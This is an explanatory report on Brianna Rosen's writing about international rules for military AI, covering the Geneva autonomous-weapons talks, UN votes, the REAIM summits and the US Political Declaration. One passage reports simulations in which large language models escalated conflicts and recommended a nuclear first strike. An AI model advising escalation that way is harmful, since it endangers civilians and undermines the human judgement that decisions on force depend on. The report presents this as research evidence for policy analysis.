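# Brianna Rosen on International Rules for Military AI and Autonomous Weapons

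## Who Brianna Rosen is and how she approaches military AI

Brianna Rosen is a scholar of national security and technology and a former US official who writes about how governments should control military uses of artificial intelligence. She spent about a decade in the US government, including time at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, before moving to the University of Oxford. Her main texts on international rules for military AI date from October 2023 to December 2024. They briefly cover the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which had made little progress in a decade, and cover in more depth the newer summits and declarations on military AI as a whole.

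### Terms and forums

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a legal definition, so the term's exact scope remains open to dispute. An AI decision-support system analyses data and advises people, for example by proposing targets, but does not itself fire.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways (2026) describe an imagined case in which intelligence analysts ask an AI decision support system to find targets in their area of operations. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst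 then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk to civilians. A person authorises the strike, but the software has determined which targets and options that person sees.

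The debate often refers to two bodies of law, international humanitarian law (IHL) and international human rights law (IHRL). IHL governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. IHRL protects individuals from abuse by states and is stricter than IHL on the use of lethal force.

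New rules on military AI could be legally binding or non-binding. States that join a treaty or protocol take on legal duties, while a government that adopts a declaration, a code of conduct or a policy states a commitment without creating a legal duty for itself.

Three forums and one declaration matter here. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the UN General Assembly in New York, every member state has a vote and resolutions can pass by majority, but resolutions on weapons are not binding. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society, and have met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026).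 The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2023 and invites other governments to endorse.

### Career and writings

Rosen also worked in the Office of the Vice President while in government, and later took a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. She came to AI through her work on drones. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) lists pieces by her from 2021 and 2023 on reining in US drone strikes and on whether the Pentagon always knows whom it is killing. When she discussed Israel's use of AI in Gaza on the Carnegie Council podcast *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), she looked to two decades of American drone strikes for clues about what would follow. Throughout her work on AI, she expects official assurances to hold up about as well as they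 did for drones.

She has also taken part in the diplomacy she writes about. ELAC's *Brianna Rosen Advises UK and US Governments Ahead of Summit* (2024) describes her as an adviser to both governments before the Seoul summit, where she chaired a panel. She therefore writes about REAIM with an insider's access and sympathies.

As of late 2026, Rosen is best described as an Executive Editor at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University, and Executive Director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. These posts are compatible with a third, Research Director for Frontier Security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which she had taken up by the spring and probably still holds. The Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's public-policy school, lists her as head of the Oxford programme, and she used that title when she published *The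 Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) in March. The IAPS profile *Brianna Rosen* lists her as Research Director and describes her as a former senior fellow at Just Security. Just Security's own *Brianna Rosen* profile lists her as an Executive Editor and still as head of the Oxford programme. That profile is probably the newest, since it already links to the site's collection on the 2026 midterm elections.

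Her texts on international rules for military AI are, in order:

- October 2023: *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, in Just Security, on the dangers of AI in drone targeting and the safeguards Washington should adopt.
- August 2024: *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, in War on the Rocks, her fullest statement, on the misconceptions behind the debate and on widening the Political Declaration.
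- September 2024: *From Principles to Action*, for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, on what the Seoul summit achieved and what states could do next.
- September 2024: *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit*, a Just Security podcast, in which she sets out the strategic dangers.
- December 2024: *The AI Presidency*, in Just Security, on what Donald Trump's return to office might do to international cooperation on AI.

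Since then she has published little on military AI diplomacy. On Just Security's podcast in February 2025 she discussed the AI Action Summit in Paris, which was about AI in general rather than military AI. She said that "AI safety" had become a politicised phrase and that "AI security" was replacing it. She also said that people had grown tired of broad declarations, and that she was more excited by technical devices that might stop rivals defecting from an arms control agreement. In 2026 she turned mostly to cyber operations and the security of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to IAPS's notice *In Foreign Affairs*, she and her colleague Jam Kraprayoon argued in April 2026 that autonomous cyber-agents are a new category of threat and need new international norms. Two of her 2026 texts concern military AI: the comment on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company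 Anthropic and the memo with Anderson-Samways. Both are about American policy, and neither discusses the Geneva talks or the summit in A Coruña.

### Three misconceptions

In her August 2024 article, Rosen wants to correct three misconceptions before anyone discusses rules. One is that military AI is a single category, like nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. She argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a law or norm that suits one use may be wrong for another. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. This duty clearly covers an autonomous drone. It might not cover the program that draws up the target list, because the program is not a weapon, even though a mistake in the list could kill the same people.

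Her remedy is to discuss specific uses, or clusters of uses with similar features. This is sensible, but diplomats would still have to agree on the clusters, and a government that wanted to shelter a particular system would have a strong incentive to dispute which cluster it belonged in. Rosen and Anderson-Samways later propose that the United States avoid this problem by having the Pentagon treat decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare" and review them all.

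Intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sort the data used in military operations, so it is another misconception that only armed forces use military AI. Rules confined to the armed forces miss some of the steps that lead to a strike. The Political Declaration has this gap because governments that endorse it undertake that their "military organizations" will adopt its principles. Rosen reads this wording to mean that the CIA and Mossad have no obligation to follow the principles, even when they use AI to identify targets for military action. The CIA is the better example, since Israel had not endorsed the declaration. She had made the same complaint about domestic policy in her 2023 Just Security article, where she asked for a single US government policy on AI in drone warfare because the Pentagon's directives do not necessarily apply to other agencies.

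Finally, Rosen challenges the belief that "responsible AI" is a sufficient standard. She draws on an argument that Kenneth Payne of King's College London made during a discussion at Wilton Park, a British government conference venue. Payne argued that AI will shift the balance of power between states, and that the most responsible course may sometimes be to regulate no further than existing law requires. If an adversary is gaining a decisive advantage from AI, a state that binds itself to stricter standards may be acting unwisely. Rosen then asks whether policymakers should restrict themselves in such a case, and what responsibility would then mean. She answers neither question, so she should not be credited with Payne's conclusion.

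Rosen's own objection is that "responsible" is so vague that each government can define it as it likes. She recalls that in years of diplomacy over cyberspace, words such as "responsibility", "security" and "rights" were often understood differently across geopolitical divides. Her concern is that rival powers disagree about what responsible use is, so a text built on the word may hide the dispute instead of settling it. Payne's argument is different because it would hold even if everyone agreed on what responsible use was.

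### Weapons, tactics and strategic risk

On the Just Security podcast after the Seoul summit, Rosen said the debate on military AI had focused on the wrong things for too long. In her view, governments had argued about how to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) while giving less attention to other applications, such as software that helps choose targets or even advises leaders on whether to go to war. She also said they had focused on tactical questions about what a given system may do on the battlefield and neglected how AI affects relations between states.

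She reported an emerging consensus on this among summit participants. That is her impression, and because the summit was about military AI in general, some agreement that autonomous weapons get too much attention was to be expected. The point about decision-support systems has support elsewhere, though. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compared them with autonomous weapons because growing attention to decision support had raised the question of where it fits in international policy talks.

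Rosen stresses three strategic risks, though she says the list is not exhaustive, and she spends longest on escalation. She separates three effects that people tend to confuse. AI may alter the balance of power that feeds a conflict, add uncertainty during one, or itself set off escalation, through an arms race or by triggering the use of nuclear weapons. She warns that faster systems leave leaders less time to judge a threat, and that a warning system may fail to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. A state could also deny an attack by claiming that a third party had tampered with its software or poisoned its data, and the victim would then struggle to know whom to respond to, and how.

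Rosen says the scenario that keeps her up at night is one in which AI lets each side foresee the other's moves months ahead, and both sides know it. This might deter an attack, but it might also tempt a government to strike first and claim self-defence against an attack still months away. Rosen thinks such a government would cite intelligence without mentioning that the intelligence was an AI prediction.

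It is uncertain how well the evidence supports this claim. Rosen's firmest evidence is that large language models have escalated conflicts in simulations, even recommending a nuclear first strike. These results show how the models respond in a game, but they are weaker evidence of what a commander would do with the models' advice. Rosen concedes much of this when she says that AI's effect on escalation depends heavily on the case.

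Interoperability, the ability of allies to fight together, is a more familiar problem. Allies who interpret the law differently or have different rules of engagement may be unable to use one another's systems or act on one another's targeting. Rosen again cites the drone programme as a precedent, since differing interpretations of international law sometimes hindered joint counterterrorism operations between the United States and European partners. She wants allies to settle these questions in advance for each use and to share their legal reviews. In *The AI Presidency* she warned that American unilateralism could create such differences between allies.

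In 2026 US allies faced a problem that had more to do with suppliers than law, and the shared legal interpretations Rosen had called for in 2024 would not have prevented it. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing "all lawful purposes", holding to its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 4 March the Pentagon notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk. Rosen pointed out that NATO members and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms. They now had to work out whether they could lawfully keep using the models and who would pay to remove them. Britain was exposed because its defence ministry gets the models through Palantir, a contractor.

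When Rosen refers to the erosion of the international order, she chiefly means the weakening of the rule against using force. On the podcast, she argued that AI will make it easier to resort to force, as drones did, and will speed up and widen wars more than drones did. The line between war and peace, already blurred since 2001, would blur further. In her 2023 Just Security article, she warns of a related legal problem, with the permissive rules of IHL, meant for the exceptional conditions of war, becoming the default and displacing protections such as the IHRL principle that force is acceptable only where bystanders are unlikely to be harmed. She adds that AI gives new tools to technology companies and terrorist groups, and that weakly governed states are the least able to cope.

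Rosen's argument rests on the drone analogy. The analogy is strongest on the threshold for using force, where there is a record, and weaker on armed groups, where she is mostly forecasting. Asked which risks governments should address first, Rosen named three possible starting points: nuclear war, existing harms such as AI-assisted targeting, and destabilising tools that terrorists could easily obtain. She declined to rank them, saying policymakers need to do "everything all at once".

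## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

Rosen has written only a few paragraphs about the treaty talks, in two articles. In her October 2023 Just Security article on drones, she reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a binding ban on some lethal autonomous weapons that July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He wanted states to adopt the ban within three years, and it would cover weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Several states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had made a similar proposal to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control and are too complex to understand or explain.

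Rosen neither endorsed nor rejected the ban. She pointed out that states could accept it in principle and still have to settle significant questions, including what legal limits keep autonomous weapons within IHL and what kind and degree of human control a strike needs to meet rules such as distinction and proportionality. They would also have to decide whether compliance with IHL is enough or a new treaty is needed. Many states wanted a new treaty, while the United States, Russia and India maintained that existing IHL should govern these weapons.

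In August 2024, Rosen wrote that the prospects for a treaty or an outright ban "appear slim" after more than a decade of debate with little progress. She argued that states are reluctant to ban uses of AI that could have great strategic value and unwilling to be open about sensitive military and intelligence tools. Rising geopolitical tension made agreement even harder. She gave no date or probability, so one failed conference cannot prove her right. Her reasons are easier to test because governments have since had to defend their positions in public.

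### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW dates from 1980, and Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far. One bans blinding lasers, and another covers explosives left behind after a war. States adopted the most recent protocol in 2003. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol.

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and the GGE first met in 2017. In November 2023 the parties gave the group the mandate it worked under until September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase made the mandate acceptable to everyone because it kept the group from deciding whether the instrument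 would be binding. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as draft articles, and those that opposed one could treat them as material for voluntary guidelines.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, described its work in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the group met for 30 days over three years. During its second session in 2024, he offered delegates a rolling text, a draft combining governments' proposals so far, and they revised it over the next two and a half years. In his view, the text moved them from stating political positions to arguing about legal, military and technical detail.

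Most treaty supporters favour a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited tier would cover weapons that no one can use lawfully, such as those whose effects operators cannot predict or limit. For the second tier, states might restrict the kinds of target a weapon may attack, limit where and for how long it may operate, and require a person to supervise it. Such rules would probably allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles over open sea, but not a drone that roams a city for days and attacks anyone who fits a profile.

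Every step in Geneva needs consensus, which in CCW practice means that a text fails if any party objects. The GGE needed consensus to adopt its report, and the parties needed it again to decide what should follow, so an opponent had more than one chance to stop or weaken a proposal. Opponents seldom have to object openly, because delegates who know that one objection can block a text will soften it in advance.

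The rule also has defenders. It keeps the main military powers in the talks, and any rules those powers accept will apply to the countries that build the weapons. In September 2026 Russia's delegate called the CCW the best possible platform and said that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. The British delegate called it "uniquely suited" to the subject.

Support for negotiations grew while the GGE worked. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

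### Why supporters also went to the General Assembly

In 2023 a group of countries led by Austria brought the subject to the General Assembly in New York, because no state has a veto there and countries that never joined the CCW can vote. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding, but it can record how many countries support a proposal, order reports and call meetings. It can also open treaty negotiations if enough members want them.

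A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The Assembly then votes again in plenary, and the totals usually differ a little because attendance differs. The table gives the plenary votes on the three resolutions about autonomous weapons that the Assembly adopted from 2023 to 2025.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote | What the Assembly did |
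|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Set up consultations in New York in 2025, open to all members |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |

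Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee considered a new draft that called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for it, five voted against and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

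The 163 votes in 2026 were cast in committee, so they aren't comparable with the plenary totals. In the committee, 164 countries had voted for the 2023 draft, 161 for the 2024 draft and 156 for the 2025 draft, so support in 2026 returned to roughly its 2023 level. The main change is that the majority wanted the Secretary-General to gather opinions in 2023 and wanted negotiations by 2026.

However, an "instrument" may be non-binding, so a vote for one is not a vote for a treaty. Counts of governments that want binding rules are lower. Løvold cites a tally of 130 countries in favour of a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists 98 as of halfway through the November conference in Geneva. Either figure is a large majority of the governments that have taken a position.

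Rosen does not discuss these resolutions. In August 2024 she cited a different Assembly resolution, adopted that March, on AI in general.

### The last expert session, September 2026

The GGE's final session ended on 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The group did adopt a report by consensus, but the text was much weaker. According to the Washington Post, relayed by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two countries forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the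 making.

In den Bosch told the same meeting that the agreed elements still include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which states had long failed to settle, though it is a working description and not a legal definition. The elements confirm that IHL applies and require enough human judgement and control to comply with it. They also contain measures on accountability and on reducing risk during a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what it is likely to do. He called this "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less enthusiastic, saying that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

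The session only partly answered the questions Rosen listed in 2023. States now agree that autonomous weapons need human control, but not on how much. The deleted requirement that a person review targets chosen by AI was one of the more concrete proposals, because it would have given commanders a specific task. A general requirement of human judgement lets each government decide what counts, as Russia wanted. Its delegate said that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves. He also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and spoke of the weapons' "big advantages". The session therefore made no progress on Rosen's third question, whether IHL suffices.

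The Review Conference, the CCW's main stocktaking meeting, is due in November. The GGE recommended that the parties endorse the elements there and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would resolve nothing, and that the parties should use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", and Britain for one that would preserve the consensus.

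### The November 2026 Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal in October, calling for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. The ICRC welcomed the seven countries' proposal.

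According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had both said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his chronology is detailed and agrees with the news agencies' reports of the outcome.

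A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates also disagreed on substance. Under one heavily qualified sentence, the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which raised Rosen's question of whether IHL suffices.

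On Friday night, treaty supporters made a series of concessions. The proposal changed from a protocol to an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

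The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that the work should take place over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which states can regulate. This is the two-tier approach again, although the explicit reference to prohibitions had been removed from the mandate hours earlier.

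The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a process that could produce either binding or optional rules. A later CCW meeting could adopt the result as a binding protocol, but that decision would also need consensus.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but his chronology of the last night suggests that Russia was mainly responsible. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The American role is clearer in the earlier weakening of the text.

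Reactions to the mandate depended mostly on what people had hoped for. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded to reporters that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

### How Rosen's forecast has fared

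Events so far fit Rosen's doubt about a treaty. Guterres's three-year deadline passed in July 2026 without a ban or negotiations. Four months later, the CCW's parties could not agree even to use the word "negotiate".

Her first reason has the most support. The main opponents are countries that develop these weapons, and according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, they resist because they want more freedom to act. Her point about secrecy has less support. The accounts of September and November describe disputes over how strict the rules should be and whether they should be binding, and barely mention disclosure of secret tools. Disclosure may come up later if states discuss how to check compliance. Geopolitical tension explains only part of the result. The United States and Russia are rivals, yet they resisted the same provisions, which suggests that a shared interest in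 the weapons mattered more than mistrust between them.

When Rosen wrote in August 2024 that states had achieved little, the GGE had no agreed elements and the Assembly had asked only for a report. Since then, states have adopted a set of elements by consensus, and a large majority in New York has called for negotiations. The CCW has also moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, with two years to do it. "Little progress" is therefore no longer a fair description of the talks. Rosen did not predict these smaller steps, but they don't contradict her forecast, which was only about a treaty.

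The new mandate's value depends on whether the drafting changes any government's mind. States avoided the question of legal force in 2023 by agreeing not to prejudge the instrument's nature, and they avoided it again in 2026. The two-year mandate ends in late 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so the administration that opposed the Assembly's call for negotiations will probably hold a veto throughout. The CCW looks unlikely to produce a binding protocol by then.

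### The consensus rule and other forums

Treaty supporters would reply that Rosen has misidentified the obstacle. They would say that most governments want rules, but the CCW's consensus procedure lets a few governments block them. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". There is good evidence for part of this argument. Schialer's plan would very probably have passed in November if a majority vote had been enough.

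States have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. After it produced only weak rules on anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated their own ban, which opened for signature in Ottawa in 1997. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. States can also use the General Assembly, where a majority can call a negotiating conference that no single state can block. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had prevented consensus.

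A treaty of this kind would disprove Rosen's forecast if read literally, but her reasons would still apply. States that value autonomous weapons could stay out, as the United States and Russia have done with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Moving the talks to another forum would remove these states' power to prevent a treaty without giving them any reason to join it. Supporters hope that a ban would restrain even countries that refuse to sign, by making the weapons disreputable and harder to sell.

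The record on landmines only partly supports them. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades. Then in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, where Russia was already laying them on a large scale.

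## The REAIM summits and the wider debate on military AI

The Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons. In February 2023 governments began a separate process on military AI as a whole, including systems used for logistics, for intelligence and to help commanders choose targets.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people attended. Vestner and François-Blouin, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, count 57 states that agreed on a joint Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News reported that 20 other governments at the summit had not signed by its end, for reasons that were then unclear.

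REAIM's Call to Action (2023) has 25 points but makes few demands. Its supporters promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They warn that adopting AI too late may leave a country at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm. They also invite states to write national strategies and companies to share good practice. The text refers to international law only in general terms and doesn't mention nuclear weapons or human rights law, both of which appeared in the next summit's document.

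The United States launched its Political Declaration at the same summit. Only states can endorse the declaration, whereas companies and universities could join the Call to Action. Governments that endorse it affirm that their use of AI in armed conflict must comply with IHL, and pledge that their armed forces will adopt principles on matters such as legal review, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by August 2024.

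### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended. Of these, 61 endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action and about 30 did not.

Rosen chaired a panel there on how to turn principles into practice. According to her Carnegie Council article, Kenneth Payne told the panel that talk about norms easily produces expressions of concern but seldom gets much further. Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain, said that states were in an innovation race and that the first mover would decide which values prevailed.

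REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 points and covers all military uses of AI. It focuses especially on AI-enabled weapons, combat decision-support systems, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It therefore covers software that draws up target lists, as Rosen had wanted.

Under the document's main principles, military AI should be ethical and "human-centric" and comply with national and international law. Humans remain responsible for its effects and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. People should keep an appropriate role in developing and using it, including judgement and control over the use of force. Armed forces should guard against malfunction and biased data, and the staff who use a system should be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs. The endorsing governments also recognise that AI could feed an arms race, cause miscalculation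 or lower the threshold for conflict. Rosen welcomed this recognition but thought the document still focused too much on the battlefield.

Governments gave up very little by endorsing these principles. Most of the 20 points use verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" or "stress". Only three use the word "commit", and they commit governments to further discussions, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. The principles also include a reassurance that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development.

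### Why governments withheld support

Rosen called the principles the "lowest common denominator" of agreement and, on the Just Security podcast, "quite banal". She was disappointed, but not surprised, that roughly a third of the governments present would not endorse them. She concluded that "responsible AI" remains contested, with democratic countries taking a more values-driven approach to preventing harm than authoritarian ones. She argued that governments were concerned despite the lack of consensus, citing a breakout session in which Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

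The refusals alone are weak evidence for the first conclusion, because a government may reject a whole text over one clause, the forum or the sponsor. Some absences were not refusals. Rosen lists Russia among the countries that did not endorse the Blueprint, but according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

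China is the most important case because it had endorsed the Call to Action the year before. Its government gave no public reason for the change. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao describes China's own principles, including a "prudent and responsible attitude", and promises to remain "open and constructive". Fox News (2024) noted that she did not explain why China had withheld support. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, called on major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race.

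*The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, which Rosen did not write, is Just Security's preview of the 2026 summit. It attributes China's refusal mainly to a clause on nuclear weapons. The clause requires humans to keep control of, and stay involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States had put almost the same sentence into the first version of the Political Declaration and removed it in November 2023.

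The nuclear clause may help explain why China did not endorse the Blueprint, but it is probably not the only reason. The Call to Action, which China endorsed, had no such clause. Yet by November 2024 Xi Jinping had agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China did not object to the basic idea. The Blueprint's wording is broader and could cover early-warning systems that only inform a decision. China may have objected to that broader wording or to the forum itself. The 2026 summit's document omitted the nuclear commitment, and China still did not endorse the document.

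China probably did not refuse because of the word "responsible". It had endorsed a 2023 text that used the word repeatedly, and its officials used it in Seoul. Chinese officials may well mean something different by the word than American officials do, as Rosen suspects, but the refusal does not show this.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, written by Afina for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, summarises the reasons other governments gave in five regional consultations in 2025. Several Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing harm, and objected to the nuclear clause because they feared it could legitimise weapons they want to abolish. Some governments had no national policy on military AI and felt unable to endorse an international one. Others wanted more on the gap between rich and poor countries, or thought that talks between states belonged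 in the UN.

These answers fit badly with Rosen's division between democratic and authoritarian countries, because many of the Latin American governments are democracies and they objected that the text was too weak. However, Afina also found the dispute that Rosen had inferred over the word "responsible". Some states thought "responsible AI" should mean preventing the technology from creating more lethal capabilities, while others thought it was responsible to adopt military AI within the law. Rosen was therefore right that the term is contested, although the refusals were poor evidence for it.

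Rosen's point about concern is also stronger than the evidence she gave for it. The Chinese remarks were private, and only she has reported them. They were about Israel's conduct, and a government can criticise Israel without being willing to limit its own forces. Ma's public warning about an arms race is somewhat better evidence. Afina's finding is stronger still, since many states that had refused the Blueprint kept attending the consultations.

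Rosen quotes two people who disagreed about whether the slow pace was acceptable. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN institute, called the Blueprint an incremental step and warned that going too fast would drive many countries away. Alexi Drew, of the ICRC, pointed out that companies were selling the systems just outside the summit's doors.

### Rosen's proposals for the Political Declaration

Rosen hoped to make more progress through the Political Declaration. In August 2024 she proposed extending it to all defence-related uses of AI, inside and outside the military chain of command, so that intelligence agencies would have to follow it too. She also wanted more countries to join, because it applied mainly to Western countries while Ukraine and Gaza were the testing grounds for military AI. After the Seoul summit, she urged American diplomats to recruit more countries, "particularly allies who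 may be among the worst abusers of this technology". On the podcast she named Israel as an ally over which Washington had leverage.

She described capacity-building as the missing part of the conversation. In her view, states that endorse the declaration should share technical tools and expertise as well as advice, so that poorer members can keep their promises. The Blueprint did include capacity-building, but she said after the summit that she had seen no long-term planning for it. Afina's findings strengthen this proposal, since if some governments hold back because they have no national policy, helping them write one might also win their endorsement.

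Rosen proposed confidence-building measures with China, based on a common interest in preventing military AI from disrupting global security and prosperity. She did not think the two sides had to agree on values first. The agreement between Biden and Xi shows how this could work, since it dealt with one shared danger without addressing their wider disagreements.

Her proposals are in tension, though. Rosen argues that states do not want to be open about sensitive intelligence tools, so a declaration covering intelligence agencies would be less likely to attract new members. Israel would be especially hard to recruit because endorsing the declaration would invite questions about its targeting in Gaza. Rosen doesn't say which goal she would give up if she had to choose, or how Washington should use its leverage.

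### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay from the second half of 2025. Support dropped immediately, with only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsing the outcome document, Pathways to Action, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More signed later, and by July the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 names, about two-thirds of them European.

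| Summit | Outcome document | Countries present | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) opens by recognising that military AI can protect civilians and help forces comply with the law if used properly, but also brings risks. Its main purpose was to turn the earlier principles into practice. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), which Rosen did not write, praises the document as more prescriptive than the Blueprint, with practical recommendations on military doctrine, procurement and testing.

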